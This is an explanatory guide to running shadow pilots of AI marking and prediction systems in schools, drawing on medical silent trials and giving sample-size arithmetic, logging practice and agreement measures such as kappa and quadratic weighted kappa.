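# Shadow pilots of AI judgement in schools: testing recommendations before official use

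## What a shadow pilot is and what it can show

A shadow pilot is a trial in which an AI system judges real cases but its output does not affect any official decision. Schools and exam boards can run one to learn how a system performs on their own pupils before it can change a mark, a placement or a referral.

Suppose a teacher gives an essay on *Macbeth* 17 out of 30 and hands it back. The AI system later scores the same essay at 21, but the teacher cannot see that score and the pupil's mark stays at 17. After a few hundred essays, the school can work out how often the two sets of marks match, how far apart they are when they differ, and whether the gap is wider for some groups of pupils. It cannot tell from these marks whether 17 or 21 was the better mark, which would need a third opinion, or what the teacher would have done after seeing the 21.

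Some schools already do something close to this. Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, which relays a BBC report, describes a trial at Wensleydale School in the Yorkshire Dales in which teachers kept marking mock exams alongside an AI system. Each extended answer cost about 45p to process, and the teachers' workload rose during the trial. The method adds work because teachers still do all their own marking. Edexec does not report whether they marked blind, without seeing the system's scores. If they saw the scores first, the two sets of marks are not independent and the comparison is much less useful.

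### The judgements it can test

Besides marking, the method applies to predicting which pupils will drop out, placing pupils in sets or courses, referring them for support and identifying suspected misconduct. The harm a mistake does varies a good deal across these uses. So does the chance that anyone ever learns the right answer, and what a pilot can compare the system with depends on that chance.

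Marking can be as low-stakes as a comment on a draft or as high-stakes as a public exam result that sits on a cut score, the score that separates a pass from a fail or one grade from the next. No later event reveals what mark an essay deserved. The nearest substitute is a reference judgement, usually a mark that several experts agree on without seeing the system's output. England's exams regulator, Ofqual (2026), calls AI promising for quality assurance and marker training but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

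A dropout prediction can eventually be checked, because the pupil either leaves or stays, but this may take years. Staff who are worried for their own reasons may also step in before then, and if the pupil stays, a sound warning looks like a false alarm. For placement, a school sees how a pupil did in the set it chose, but not how the same pupil would have done in another set. For referral, the pupils whom teachers refer are assessed and the rest often are not, so a system that spots an overlooked child can appear to have made a mistake. Misconduct is probably the hardest case, because a false accusation can do a pupil lasting harm and nobody finds out what happened without a confession or hard evidence. A panel's verdict doesn't settle the question, since it is also a human judgement.

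### Four arrangements

People in education use "pilot" to mean very different things. It helps to ask of any pilot who sees the system's output and whether they see it before they decide.

| Arrangement | Who sees the output | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | Researchers, long after the decisions | Whether the system can match judgements on old cases | Whether it copes with this year's cases in the school's own files |
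| Silent phase | The pilot team, while teachers decide live cases without it | Agreement on live cases, technical faults, gaps between groups of pupils | What teachers would do with a recommendation |
| Reveal phase | The teacher, after recording a judgement; the official decision stays as it was | Acceptance, over-trust, reasons for rejection | How teachers respond when the response counts |
| Official use with human review | The teacher, before the decision | Effects on real marks, workload and pupils | What the teacher would have decided alone |

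A project can easily move from testing to official use without anyone noticing. Tes (2024) reported that AQA, England's biggest exam board, had compared AI marks with senior examiners' marks on past exam questions, which is a test on past data. AQA planned a similar comparison on that summer's GCSE and A-level exams. The comparison alone would not change any grades, but AQA also meant to use the process to find and correct aberrant marking by individual examiners. Once a flag from the system can lead to a corrected mark, the system is in official use, even if no candidate receives a mark from a machine.

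Other projects called pilots are in official use from the first day. Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial 'not looking to replace humans'* (2026) describes ten British universities trying the Graide platform under Jisc, the body that supports universities with digital infrastructure. The platform drafts marks and feedback, academics confirm them, and students receive them. Singapore's Education Ministry has built a lower-stakes example, Markly, which drafts feedback on essays. The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* explains that teachers review, edit or reject its suggestions before pupils see them, and that one teacher in the pilot has chosen not to use its grading feature. A comment on a sixth draft matters little, but pupils are still reading the system's comments, and nobody has a record of what the teacher would have written without them.

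Keeping a human in the loop can also be difficult in practice, according to early findings from Jisc's pilots in 38 colleges and universities, reported in FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*. Parallel marking helped in those pilots, and it brings part of a shadow pilot back into live use.

For hospital laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting with a silent period on live cases, then testing whether users understand the system and show automation bias (the habit of going along with a machine's output), and only then running a limited pilot with explicit human approval. This sequence is advice rather than a finding, but it makes sense for schools too, with the reveal phase replacing the tests on users. New Zealand's writing test is a school case that went from trial to official marking.

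### Agreement is not acceptance

Agreement is the share of cases in which the system and a person independently reach the same judgement. Acceptance is the share of cases in which a person's judgement matches the system's recommendation after they have seen it. A silent phase can measure agreement but not acceptance, because nobody sees the recommendations.

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a silent phase covers 100 pass-or-fail essays, and the system's recommendation matches the teacher's judgement on 70. On the other 30, a panel of experts agrees with the teacher 18 times and with the system 12 times. Now suppose teachers are shown the recommendations and keep their judgement wherever the two match.

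- If they never budge, acceptance is 70%.
- If they give way every time, acceptance is 100%. They correct 12 mistakes and throw away 18 sound judgements, which leaves the pupils worse off than no system at all.
- If they switch to the recommendation in exactly the 12 cases where the system is right, acceptance is 82%. It is also 82% if they switch in 12 of the cases where it is wrong.

The silent data are the same in all of these cases. Combined with the panel's verdicts, they show that over-trust, meaning accepting a wrong recommendation when one's own judgement was right or would have been, could affect at most 18 of these 100 essays. The actual number, from 0 to 18, depends on the teachers.

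Measuring reliance also requires a user who has seen the AI's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) lists the usual measures, such as how many incorrect suggestions a user accepts or how often a user changes an answer to match the AI's. It defines over-reliance as attempting to follow AI advice on a problem the user would solve better alone, so identifying it also requires knowing how the user does without the advice. This is why teachers in a reveal phase have to make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that a silent trial can support claims about how a system behaves locally in real time, but cannot by itself establish how clinicians and the system will affect each other in routine care.

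A reveal phase does not completely close the gap between the pilot and official use. Teachers know that their responses have no consequences, so they may take more or less care than they would in official use with 60 scripts left to mark.

### Silent trials in medicine

Shadow pilots are best documented in hospitals, where researchers call them silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international group on silent trials, credits Anna Goldenberg of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with first publicising their importance, in a 2019 paper. In 2020, McCradden and others included a silent phase in an ethical framework for medical AI. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard". The best-documented example from the Toronto hospital illustrates why.

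*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' scans while the clinicians, who never saw the predictions, treated the children as usual. Over 523 kidneys the AUC was 0.50, and at the threshold the team had set, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

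The team looked for what had changed. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model age and side as extra inputs barely helped. The main fault was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and read them in again, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data and tested it on a further group of patients, where it scored 0.91. The further group was needed because cases used to repair a system are no longer a fair test of it.

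No child received worse care because of the failure, and a test on past data had shown no sign of it. During the trial, Kwong and colleagues asked clinicians for their views in team meetings and surveyed 44 families, of whom 68% supported the use of AI in their care, but they did not measure what surgeons would do with a wrong prediction.

McCradden's group is the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, or CANAIRI. In its founding commentary, in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note that the same design is also called "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation", and argue that hospitals use it too seldom and too narrowly. Besides accuracy, a silent trial can test data security, the choice of risk thresholds, the fit with daily work and fairness to local groups of patients. CANAIRI prefers the name "translational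 trial" for this wider version, which also covers human factors and the law.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow existing practice is. A search of three databases for silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 found 891 articles, of which the review kept 75. These overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUC, precision and recall. Far fewer checked the system's outputs on the spot against patients' actual clinical condition, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies included relatively little about how people interact with the system or about consulting those it affects. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov added that some trials relied on metrics that "weren't clinically useful". As of February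 2026, silent trials still had no formal guidelines, and CANAIRI was working on some.

Shadow pilots are a sound idea for schools to borrow from medicine, but medicine has carried them out unevenly. The medical literature covers well how to catch a system that fails on live data. It has much less on how to check whether a system's outputs are correct and on how staff behave, and a school needs to know both.

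### What carries over to schools

Problems like the Toronto file-format fault can also arise in schools. A system that a supplier tested on typed essays may meet scanned handwriting, a new exam question, or a year group with more pupils who are still learning English. Only live cases, passing through the school's own files, will show these problems. Schools can also adopt the practice of setting a threshold beforehand. Kwong and colleagues aimed to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because their clinicians thought missing one was especially harmful. Before a school counts how many struggling pupils a system missed, it likewise has to decide what share the system should catch. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* includes two further checks in the silent stage, fairness across subgroups and deliberately difficult inputs, and neither depends on anything medical.

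Checking predictions against a known outcome is harder in schools than in medicine. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, that predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months, with the predictions hidden from clinicians. The hospital could then compare each prediction with the actual length of stay. There is no equivalent fact for checking a judgement of an essay, and medicine does not always have one either. In Toronto, "obstructed" meant that a surgeon had operated, so the outcome partly reflects surgeons' decisions, much as a referral partly reflects teachers' habits. Where the true outcome is years away, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier one that correlates with it. For dropout, that might be attendance in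 the following term.

An exam board has tens of thousands of scripts in a subject, but a single school may see only a handful of misconduct cases in a year, too few to estimate a system's error rate. The Toronto clinicians had a research team to run the model. In a school, the person who sets up the system may well also mark the essays, which makes it hard to keep the system's output from the marker. The hospital's ethics reviewers approved the Toronto study and did not require written consent from parents. Most schools have no such board, and a waiver given to a hospital does not cover them.

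A good result also doesn't change the rules on who may decide. Ofqual holds that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks its current regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions. This would still apply if an exam board found perfect agreement between AI and human marks across a whole summer's scripts.

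## Setting up the pilot and keeping recommendations out of decisions

Most of the work in a shadow pilot comes before the first case. If a school waits until it has collected a few hundred AI marks to ask what they mean, it may be unable to tell which version of the system produced them or whether teachers saw them before marking. The steps below are in the order a pilot team has to take them. The running example is an English department that wants to test an AI marker on Year 10 mock-exam essays, each worth 30 marks.

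### Defining the decision

The question "Could the system replace the second marker who checks a teacher's mark on a Year 10 literature essay?" is specific enough to test because it specifies the decision, who would use the output and when they would use it. "Can AI mark essays?" is too vague. If the department later wants the system to draft the first mark, it needs another pilot, because teachers would then see the AI's mark before forming their own view.

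A medical review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, says such a definition needs to cover who receives the output, when the system runs, what information is available at that moment, what action follows and how staff handle errors. The available information is easy to get wrong. A dropout model meant for October must use only what the school knew in October, even if the team runs it in March with two terms of attendance data on file.

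Tests on past data can have the same problem. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside live hospital records, notes that a silent deployment can expose tests that excluded patients based on information nobody could have had at the time of the prediction. A supplier that tested its dropout model only on pupils who sat the summer exams would make this mistake, because many pupils who dropped out never sat them.

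The team should put the definition in writing. *Ethics, in Principle and Practice* (Jisc, 2026) reports that participants in Jisc's marking pilots wanted a rationale document before anyone signs off a use of AI. The document would give the reasons for the use, its benefits to each group and its risks. *How Districts Can Align AI with Students' Civil Rights* (Burch, Byon and colleagues, 2026), a study of large American school districts, also recommends assigning one named official to every high-stakes use before anyone switches the tool on. That official may consult a committee but cannot leave the decision to it. In a shadow pilot, the same person needs the power to stop the trial.

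### Measures, thresholds and stop rules

A team with 300 essays can calculate exact agreement, agreement within one, two or three marks, and the average gap for every class and every question. Some of these figures will look good by luck, so the team picks one main measure and writes down exactly what counts as the same judgement before collecting any data.

AQA's research on past exam questions shows how much the definition of agreement matters. According to the slides for GradeMaker's *AI in Assessment Webinar* (2024), the AI's mark matched the senior examiner's exactly on at least 80% of answers to questions worth three or four marks, and came within one mark on all of them. On six-mark questions, at least 65% matched exactly and at least 80% came within one mark. Agreement within one mark is a weak test on short questions, because a system that gave 2 to every answer on a three-mark question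 would pass it on every answer except those that deserved zero.

A target also needs a baseline. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how staff at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation agree outcome measures with clinical experts and set targets relative to standard practice before they build a model. For the English department, standard practice is two teachers marking the same essay without seeing each other's marks. If they come within two marks of each other 75% of the time, it makes little sense to demand 95% from the system. Many schools have never measured how often their teachers agree. Burch and colleagues advise districts without a baseline to create one from the period before the AI arrives.

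The plan then sets out which results would lead to official use, a longer pilot or a stop, and the date on which somebody will judge them. A later section covers how to choose the numbers. *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools*, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's guidance for schools, includes the question of how long to use a tool before assessing success or failure, which is much easier to answer honestly before anyone becomes attached to the tool.

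Stop rules are for trouble during the run. Sensible grounds for a pause are that

- a marker saw an output before locking a judgement,
- pupils' work went somewhere the contract does not allow,
- the supplier changed the model, or
- more than 5% of scripts reached the system with pages missing.

A good early result should not end the pilot. If the team checks agreement every week and stops the first time it clears the threshold, an inadequate system will pass too often, because one lucky week is enough.

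### Random samples and hard cases

A random sample gives each eligible case a known chance of selection, so the result applies to the whole year group. But it contains few of the cases that worry teachers most, such as essays near a cut score, unusual answers or very poor handwriting. A sample weighted towards those cases reveals faults faster but gives a misleading overall figure.

A department might have 1,000 essays, of which 100 are hard. If the system agrees with teachers on 50% of the hard essays and 90% of the rest, its true overall agreement is 86%. A team that picks 100 hard essays and 100 ordinary ones will find about 70% agreement. It can get the right figure by weighting each group by its share of all the essays (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%), but only if it recorded how it chose them. If teachers hand over "some interesting ones", weighting can't correct the result. New Zealand's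 writing test, discussed in a later section, also used targeted samples.

Most schools should draw a random sample for the main measure and add a smaller set of hard cases, reported separately. The team also has to list every eligible case, including those the system failed to process. If the team drops 40 handwritten scripts that failed to upload, the agreement figure will cover only pupils whose handwriting was neat enough for the system to process.

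### How many cases

For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed to estimate a percentage is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected share, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If the department expects 80% agreement and wants to know it to within 3 percentage points, it needs 3.8416 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0009, which comes to 683 essays.

That figure does not cover subgroups. If a tenth of the pupils are still learning English, the sample contains about 68 of their essays, and the margin of error for that group is about 9.5 points either way. An observed 80% could reflect a true rate of roughly 70% to 90%. Matching the full sample's precision would take 683 essays from that group, which most schools will never have.

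The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but essays marked by the same teacher are not. A severe marker will repeatedly disagree with the system in the same direction, so the thirtieth essay from that marker adds less information than the first from a new one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. In this formula, m is the number of essays per marker, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in agreement that comes from differences between markers. With 30 essays per marker and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the pilot needs 683 × 2.45, or about 1,674 essays, from 56 markers.

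Giving each marker only 10 scripts lowers the design effect to 1.45 and the total to about 991 scripts, but the team then has to recruit 100 markers. The ICC of 0.05 is a guess, which the team should replace with an estimate from its own data.

A department of six teachers with 30 essays each has 180 essays. If the six are treated as a sample of English teachers in general, those essays provide about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. If the school only wants to know how the system compares with these six teachers, it can leave out the correction for markers, and the margin is about 6 points. The school can't distinguish 80% agreement from 84% in either case.

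Rare events are even harder to measure. If a misconduct detector makes no false accusations in 60 innocent cases, its true rate of false accusations could still be about 5%, because a detector with that rate would make none in 60 such cases about one time in twenty. To get firm answers about rare events or small groups, schools will have to pool cases with other schools that use the same protocol and version of the system.

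### Fixing the version, the prompt and the inputs

Before the run, the team records the exact model version, the full prompt, the mark scheme and any example essays, the settings, and each step between the pupil's paper and the system. That includes scanning and the file format, which was the main fault in the Toronto kidney trial. Recording the product name is not enough, because the supplier may replace the model behind it overnight, and a teacher who adds a line to the prompt also changes the system.

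Even a fixed system may give different answers to the same essay. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) reports that several institutions ran the same work through an AI system more than once and got slightly different outputs. Jisc points out that educators also differ in their judgements, and that moderation exists to reduce these differences. This is a good reason to measure the consistency of both the system and the teachers. The English department could run 50 essays through the system three times each, having decided beforehand that the first run counts. If the system gives an essay 17 on Monday and 21 on Tuesday, a teacher who marks consistently will match it only some of the time.

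Some AI tools learn from the teacher's own feedback. According to Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Graide, one of the tools in Jisc's pilots, suggests comments by matching new work to the comments an educator has already given on similar work. If such a tool keeps learning during a shadow pilot, it changes with every script, and it agrees with the teacher partly because it is imitating them. The team has to freeze the tool after a training set and test it on other scripts, preferably with other markers as well.

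If the supplier withdraws a version halfway through, the team starts a new series and does not combine it with the old one. The contract should require notice of changes and access to the data the team needs for its checks. The team can usually find upload faults by rehearsing on 20 old scripts, which are excluded from the results.

### Running the system and locking the judgement

The pilot needs a marker to judge the essays, an operator to run the system, and an analyst to compare the results. In a small school, one person may have to be both operator and analyst, but that person should not mark any essay in the sample.

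Once the teacher enters and confirms a mark, nobody can overwrite the pilot's copy of it. The operator can release the system's output only after this point. The output goes only to the analyst in the silent phase, but in the reveal phase it goes to the teacher, who records a second response in a separate field. A teacher who mistyped 17 as 71 can add a correction with a reason, and the log keeps both entries. Ordinary moderation can still change the official mark later.

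For marking, the safest arrangement is to run the system after the teacher has locked the mark, because there is no output to leak before then. This is harder with predictions about pupils, since the system has to work from what the school knew at the time. Great Ormond Street Hospital handled this in its length-of-stay trial by generating each prediction at admission and storing it out of clinicians' sight.

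### The log

A usable log has one row for each case and keeps every earlier entry. A spreadsheet works only if teachers enter marks through a form that adds the time automatically and nobody can edit old rows. The entries below are for the *Macbeth* essay that a teacher marked at 17 and the system at 21.

| Field | Example entry | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Essay 0412, random sample | Whether the sample matches the plan |
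| Inputs present | Three of four pages, mark scheme version 2 | Whether the system and the teacher judged the same work |
| Model version | Supplier's version number, prompt 3, first run | Whether results belong in the same series |
| Output | 21 out of 30, with the system's reasons | Agreement, failures and gaps between repeat runs |
| Confidence | "High", as the system gave it | Whether confident outputs are right more often |
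| Human judgement | 17 out of 30, marker F, no later change | Agreement by marker, and any change of mind |
| Timestamps | Mark locked 16:10, system run 18:00, output first opened two days later | Whether the judgement came before the output |
| Who saw what | Analyst only | Whether an output reached anyone who decides |

Here the log shows that the system missed a page, so the four-mark gap may have nothing to do with how it judges essays. Failed runs also need a row, with the output field marked as a failure.

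Some systems give no measure of confidence, and for these the team should leave the field blank. If the team asks a chatbot afterwards how sure it was, the answer is a new output that may have little to do with the first.

### How recommendations leak

The AI's outputs usually leak in ordinary ways. The marking platform may display the AI score beside the box for the teacher's mark, or a folder may list the scripts in order of AI score. Sometimes a head of department who has seen the early results remarks that one class's marks look generous, and the teacher marks the next batch more harshly without having seen any of the AI scores.

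The team can detect direct leaks from the times in the log. If marker F opened an output at 15:52 and locked the mark at 16:10, the team can no longer use that case to measure agreement and reports it as a breach. Indirect leaks show up only as patterns in the marks. Markers may start to give the system's exact score more often, or their later corrections may mostly move towards it. If agreement rises from 62% in the first fortnight to 78% in the third, with the same version of the system, the cause could be a leak, or the later essays may be easier. To find out, the team can have someone with no connection to the pilot mark a random batch from each fortnight. If that person's agreement with the system stays flat while the department's rises, a leak is the more likely explanation.

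A person can also start to judge cases as a system would without seeing its outputs on them. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes how Mandy Rickard, at the Toronto children's hospital, began to predict the kidney model's outputs while it was still in its silent trial. Over three years, the share of children with swollen kidneys whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The research team called this induced belief revision, an unconscious intuition that users develop through collecting and labelling the data for a model. This is one person's record, and other things may have changed over the period, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is. It is still a good reason to keep teachers who mark in the pilot from preparing its data, and to measure the baseline before that preparation begins.

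### When the silent system finds a mistake

The analyst will eventually find a large disagreement, such as an essay that the teacher marked 9 and the system marked 24. The system may have misread the essay, or the teacher may have missed its last two pages. If everyone follows the protocol and says nothing in order to protect the data, the pupil may be left with a wrong mark.

AQA planned to test AI on live exam data in the summer of 2024, in subjects with tens of thousands of entries. The results that summer were for research only and would not influence marking or awarding. Corrections to examiners' marking were to come later. Tes asked whether it would be an ethical problem to leave students' marks unchanged in light of the findings. AQA answered that it did not "yet know whether the approach is robust or not" and had to test further before using it in marking.

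AQA does not appear to have published the results of that test. The e-Assessment Association's *New AQA research examines whether AI can write high-stakes exam questions* describes a later AQA study on a different topic, which gave 203 students a biology paper to compare questions written by AI and by people. The original idea was still under discussion in January 2026, when Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI could help detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. But *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, official guidance from June 2026, says that examiners mark all written exams.

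AQA's answer is a good reason to leave a mark unchanged when an untested system disagrees with it, but a weaker reason not to look at the script again. Exam boards already have examiners review doubtful marks. Under the rules in AQA's *Quality assessment*, two examiners mark some answers, and a senior examiner decides the mark if theirs differ by more than a small tolerance. A large gap between the AI's mark and the examiner's could send a script through the same process without anyone having to trust the AI's mark.

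A school can do this on a small scale by setting in its protocol the gap between the teacher's mark and the system's, say eight marks out of 30, that triggers a fresh look. Once the first mark is locked, the analyst passes any script with a gap that large to a senior teacher, without the system's score and mixed in with an equal number of scripts drawn at random. If the senior teacher finds an error, the school corrects the mark in the usual way before results go out, but the comparison still uses the original mark.

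The random scripts keep the senior teacher from assuming that every script in the pile has a problem. They also test whether the flags are useful, which AQA said it did not know. If the senior teacher finds errors in 12 of 40 flagged scripts and 2 of 40 random ones, the flags are useful. If the two numbers are about equal, the flags add nothing.

Correcting a mark after the system flags a script is an exception to the rule that the system's output has no effect on any official decision, because the flag determined which scripts got a second look. The protocol should state this exception, and the report should give the number of corrected marks. The corrections are also somewhat unfair to pupils outside the sample, who get no extra check, but leaving a known error in place would not help them.

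Withholding the AI's outputs must not delay help for a pupil in danger. If an essay describes violence at home or an intention to self-harm, whoever finds it takes the pupil's own words to the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, on the same day. If the analyst plans to open the outputs in July, that is too late to act on a warning from November, so the protocol has to name someone outside the marking who checks for such warnings every school day. Teachers keep their usual duty to report what they read.

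A risk score is harder to deal with than a pupil's own words. If staff act on every high dropout score, the system is in official use, and the pilot team can no longer compare its predictions with what would have happened without intervention. Under the protocol, the team can reasonably withhold untested dropout scores while passing on specific evidence of harm. When staff do step in, the team logs it and reports the results with and without those pupils. Leaving live self-harm scores unread for a term would be hard to defend, so it is better to test a system that predicts self-harm on past data first.

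### Parallel marking in Jisc's pilots

Jisc's pilots of 2025–26 are a useful source on what happens when staff try to keep their own judgement separate from the machine's. Published counts of the participating institutions differ. Times Higher Education reports ten universities trying Graide and five more institutions trying another tool, TeacherMatic. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI in assessment* counts 38 colleges and universities across Graide, TeacherMatic and a third tool, Keath. An earlier Jisc post, *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot*, counts 14 colleges and 21 universities, 35 in total, but lists 37 names. Institutions probably joined along the way. A second strand of the pilots tried custom assistants built on general tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

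Few of these were shadow pilots. Some institutions put the tools into live assessment, while others used old student work. The closest to a silent test may be the one in *Can Copilot be your Wingman for Marking and Feedback?* by Cheng, Hoskins and colleagues. They gave a Copilot agent only the assignment brief and the marking criteria, ran it on work that module leaders had already marked, and shared none of its output with students. The agent could not influence the marks, which already existed, but this was a test on past data.

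In the live pilots, Jisc found two problems with oversight. AI feedback that looks like a complete evaluation can influence the educator's judgement, and educators can end up only glancing at the feedback before clicking "next". Staff adopted the tools to save time, and reviewing everything thoroughly would use up most of the time saved, so Jisc does not attribute this to laziness.

Parallel marking, which Jisc also calls dual marking, was one approach that helped. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then gives the tool comments on both the work and the feedback so that it can write a second draft. A shadow pilot can borrow only the first half of this procedure, because in the second half the AI's draft goes back to the student, which is official use. The teacher also needs to record a complete mark, not just notes, before seeing the AI's. "Good structure,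 thin on context" could fit a mark of 15 or 20, so a teacher who has written only that can drift to the system's mark without the notes showing it.

### Telling families and protecting data

Even a pilot that changes no marks sends children's work to a computer system, often one run by an outside company. The Toronto team avoided part of this problem by running its software on a local computer, without sending data over the internet. A school with a commercial marking tool usually cannot do this, so it should remove names before upload, send only what the system needs, and settle in the contract how long the supplier keeps the work and whether it may use the work to train models. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania gives similar advice and notes that federal privacy laws on pupil records and children's online data may apply to American schools.

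British data protection law required each institution in Jisc's pilots to choose a legal basis for processing personal data. Some relied on their legitimate interests, while others asked for consent. Jisc's *The Value of Student Consent* (2026) adds that participants reached different conclusions on whether consent was a valid basis. A British state school may well rely on a different basis, its public task, and should ask its data protection officer before copying a university's choice.

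Whatever the legal basis, families should hear about the pilot before it starts. In Jisc's pilots, institutions had to tell students, and some let them opt out. Students worried about fairness and AI replacing teachers, as well as their data. In Jisc's experience, the explanation tends to work best when it comes from students' own educators. A letter home should say which work the system will read, that its output will not set any mark, what happens if it exposes an error, who looks for signs of danger, and how to object. Schools can start from the draft letter and parents' guide linked in the guide to No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a system for mock English exams that 14 schools piloted in the summer of 2026.

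If a third of families opt out, and most of them are families of weaker writers, the results no longer describe the whole year group. The school can check for this by comparing the aggregate marks teachers gave to pupils who took part and those who opted out, without sending any of the withheld essays to the system.

The log also ranks teachers by how often they disagree with the system. If they suspect that the head will use it in appraisals, they have good reason to find out the system's recommendations and match them. The plan should rule out that use and identify each teacher by a code instead of by name.

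### Workload

A shadow pilot can measure the time that official use would add for scanning, uploading and repairs, but not the marking time it would save.

Marking alongside the system added to teachers' workload at Wensleydale School. Edexec reports that the head, Julia Polley, hopes the system will provide faster and more detailed feedback and reduce the bias that can arise when teachers know the pupils they are marking. The school's trial could test whether it reduces bias if some teachers marked scripts without names, but Edexec gives no details of the comparison and no figures for agreement between teachers and the system.

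At Wensleydale's price of about 45p per extended answer, the 1,674 essays in the sample-size example would cost about £750, and two extra runs of 50 essays would add £45. Staff time is the larger expense. A second teacher who marks 200 essays for the baseline, at ten minutes each, spends more than 33 hours on it, and checking flagged scripts and tracking down missing pages take additional time. The school has to free those hours before the pilot starts, because tired markers will make the system look better or worse than it is.

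## Comparing the system's judgements with human judgements

By the end of the silent phase, the English department has two marks for every essay, one from the teacher and one from the system. Several standard measures describe how closely the two sets of marks agree, and the same marks can show good agreement on one measure and poor agreement on another. If a supplier reports only one measure, the school should ask for the others.

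### Five measures of agreement

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Cases with identical judgements ÷ all cases | Whether the misses were by 1 mark or 15, and how many matches came from luck |
| Adjacent agreement | Cases within a set distance, often one mark ÷ all cases | A steady lean in one direction, if it stays within that distance |
| Mean signed difference | Sum of (system's mark − human mark) ÷ number of cases | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |
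| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) | The size of each disagreement, and how much the figure depends on the mix of results |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ | The direction of the errors, and how much the figure depends on the spread of marks |

In Cohen's kappa, pₒ is the share of cases on which the two markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In QWK, O is the number of essays that got mark i from the teacher and mark j from the system, and E is the number expected by chance. Because QWK squares the gap between the two marks, one six-mark gap counts as much as 36 one-mark gaps.

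Two invented groups of 100 pass-or-fail essays show why exact agreement needs kappa beside it.

| | Both pass | Only the teacher passes | Only the system passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Second group | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 |

In the first group, the teacher and the system each pass half the essays, so chance would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the second group, each passes 90 essays, so chance would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. The system passed all ten of the essays the teacher failed in this group. A system that passed every essay would have agreed with the teacher on 90 of them, ten more than this one did.

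Kappa can also make a decent system look poor. If the four cells are 85, 5, 5 and 5, agreement is 90% but kappa is only 0.44, because so few pupils failed. If they are 45, 5, 5 and 45, agreement is still 90% but kappa is 0.80. The simplest protection is to publish the four cells, so that readers can see how many fails there were and how the system judged them.

QWK has a similar weakness, because it falls when marks are less spread out, even if the gaps between the two sets of marks stay the same size. When both sets have the same average, QWK equals 1 minus the mean squared gap divided by the sum of the two variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD, the usual measure of spread). Suppose the mean squared gap is 9, so a typical gap is about three marks. If both sets have an SD of 6, QWK is 1 − 9 ÷ 72, or 0.88. In a year group where both sets have an SD of only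 3, it is 1 − 9 ÷ 18, or 0.50.

All these measures can miss a tendency to mark weak essays too high and strong essays too low, which matters a great deal to pupils. Suppose a teacher gives five essays 8, 13, 17, 21 and 26 out of 30, and the system gives them 12, 15, 17, 19 and 22. The mean signed difference is zero, QWK is 0.84, and both sets of marks put the essays in the same order, but the system has given the weakest essay four marks more than the teacher did and the strongest four fewer.

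### Human marks are not the truth

Suppose each essay has a right answer, pass or fail, and two teachers each get it right 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 81% of essays and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A system that never made a mistake would agree with either teacher on only 90%. If a system agrees with one of them on 95%, it must be repeating at least half of that teacher's mistakes.

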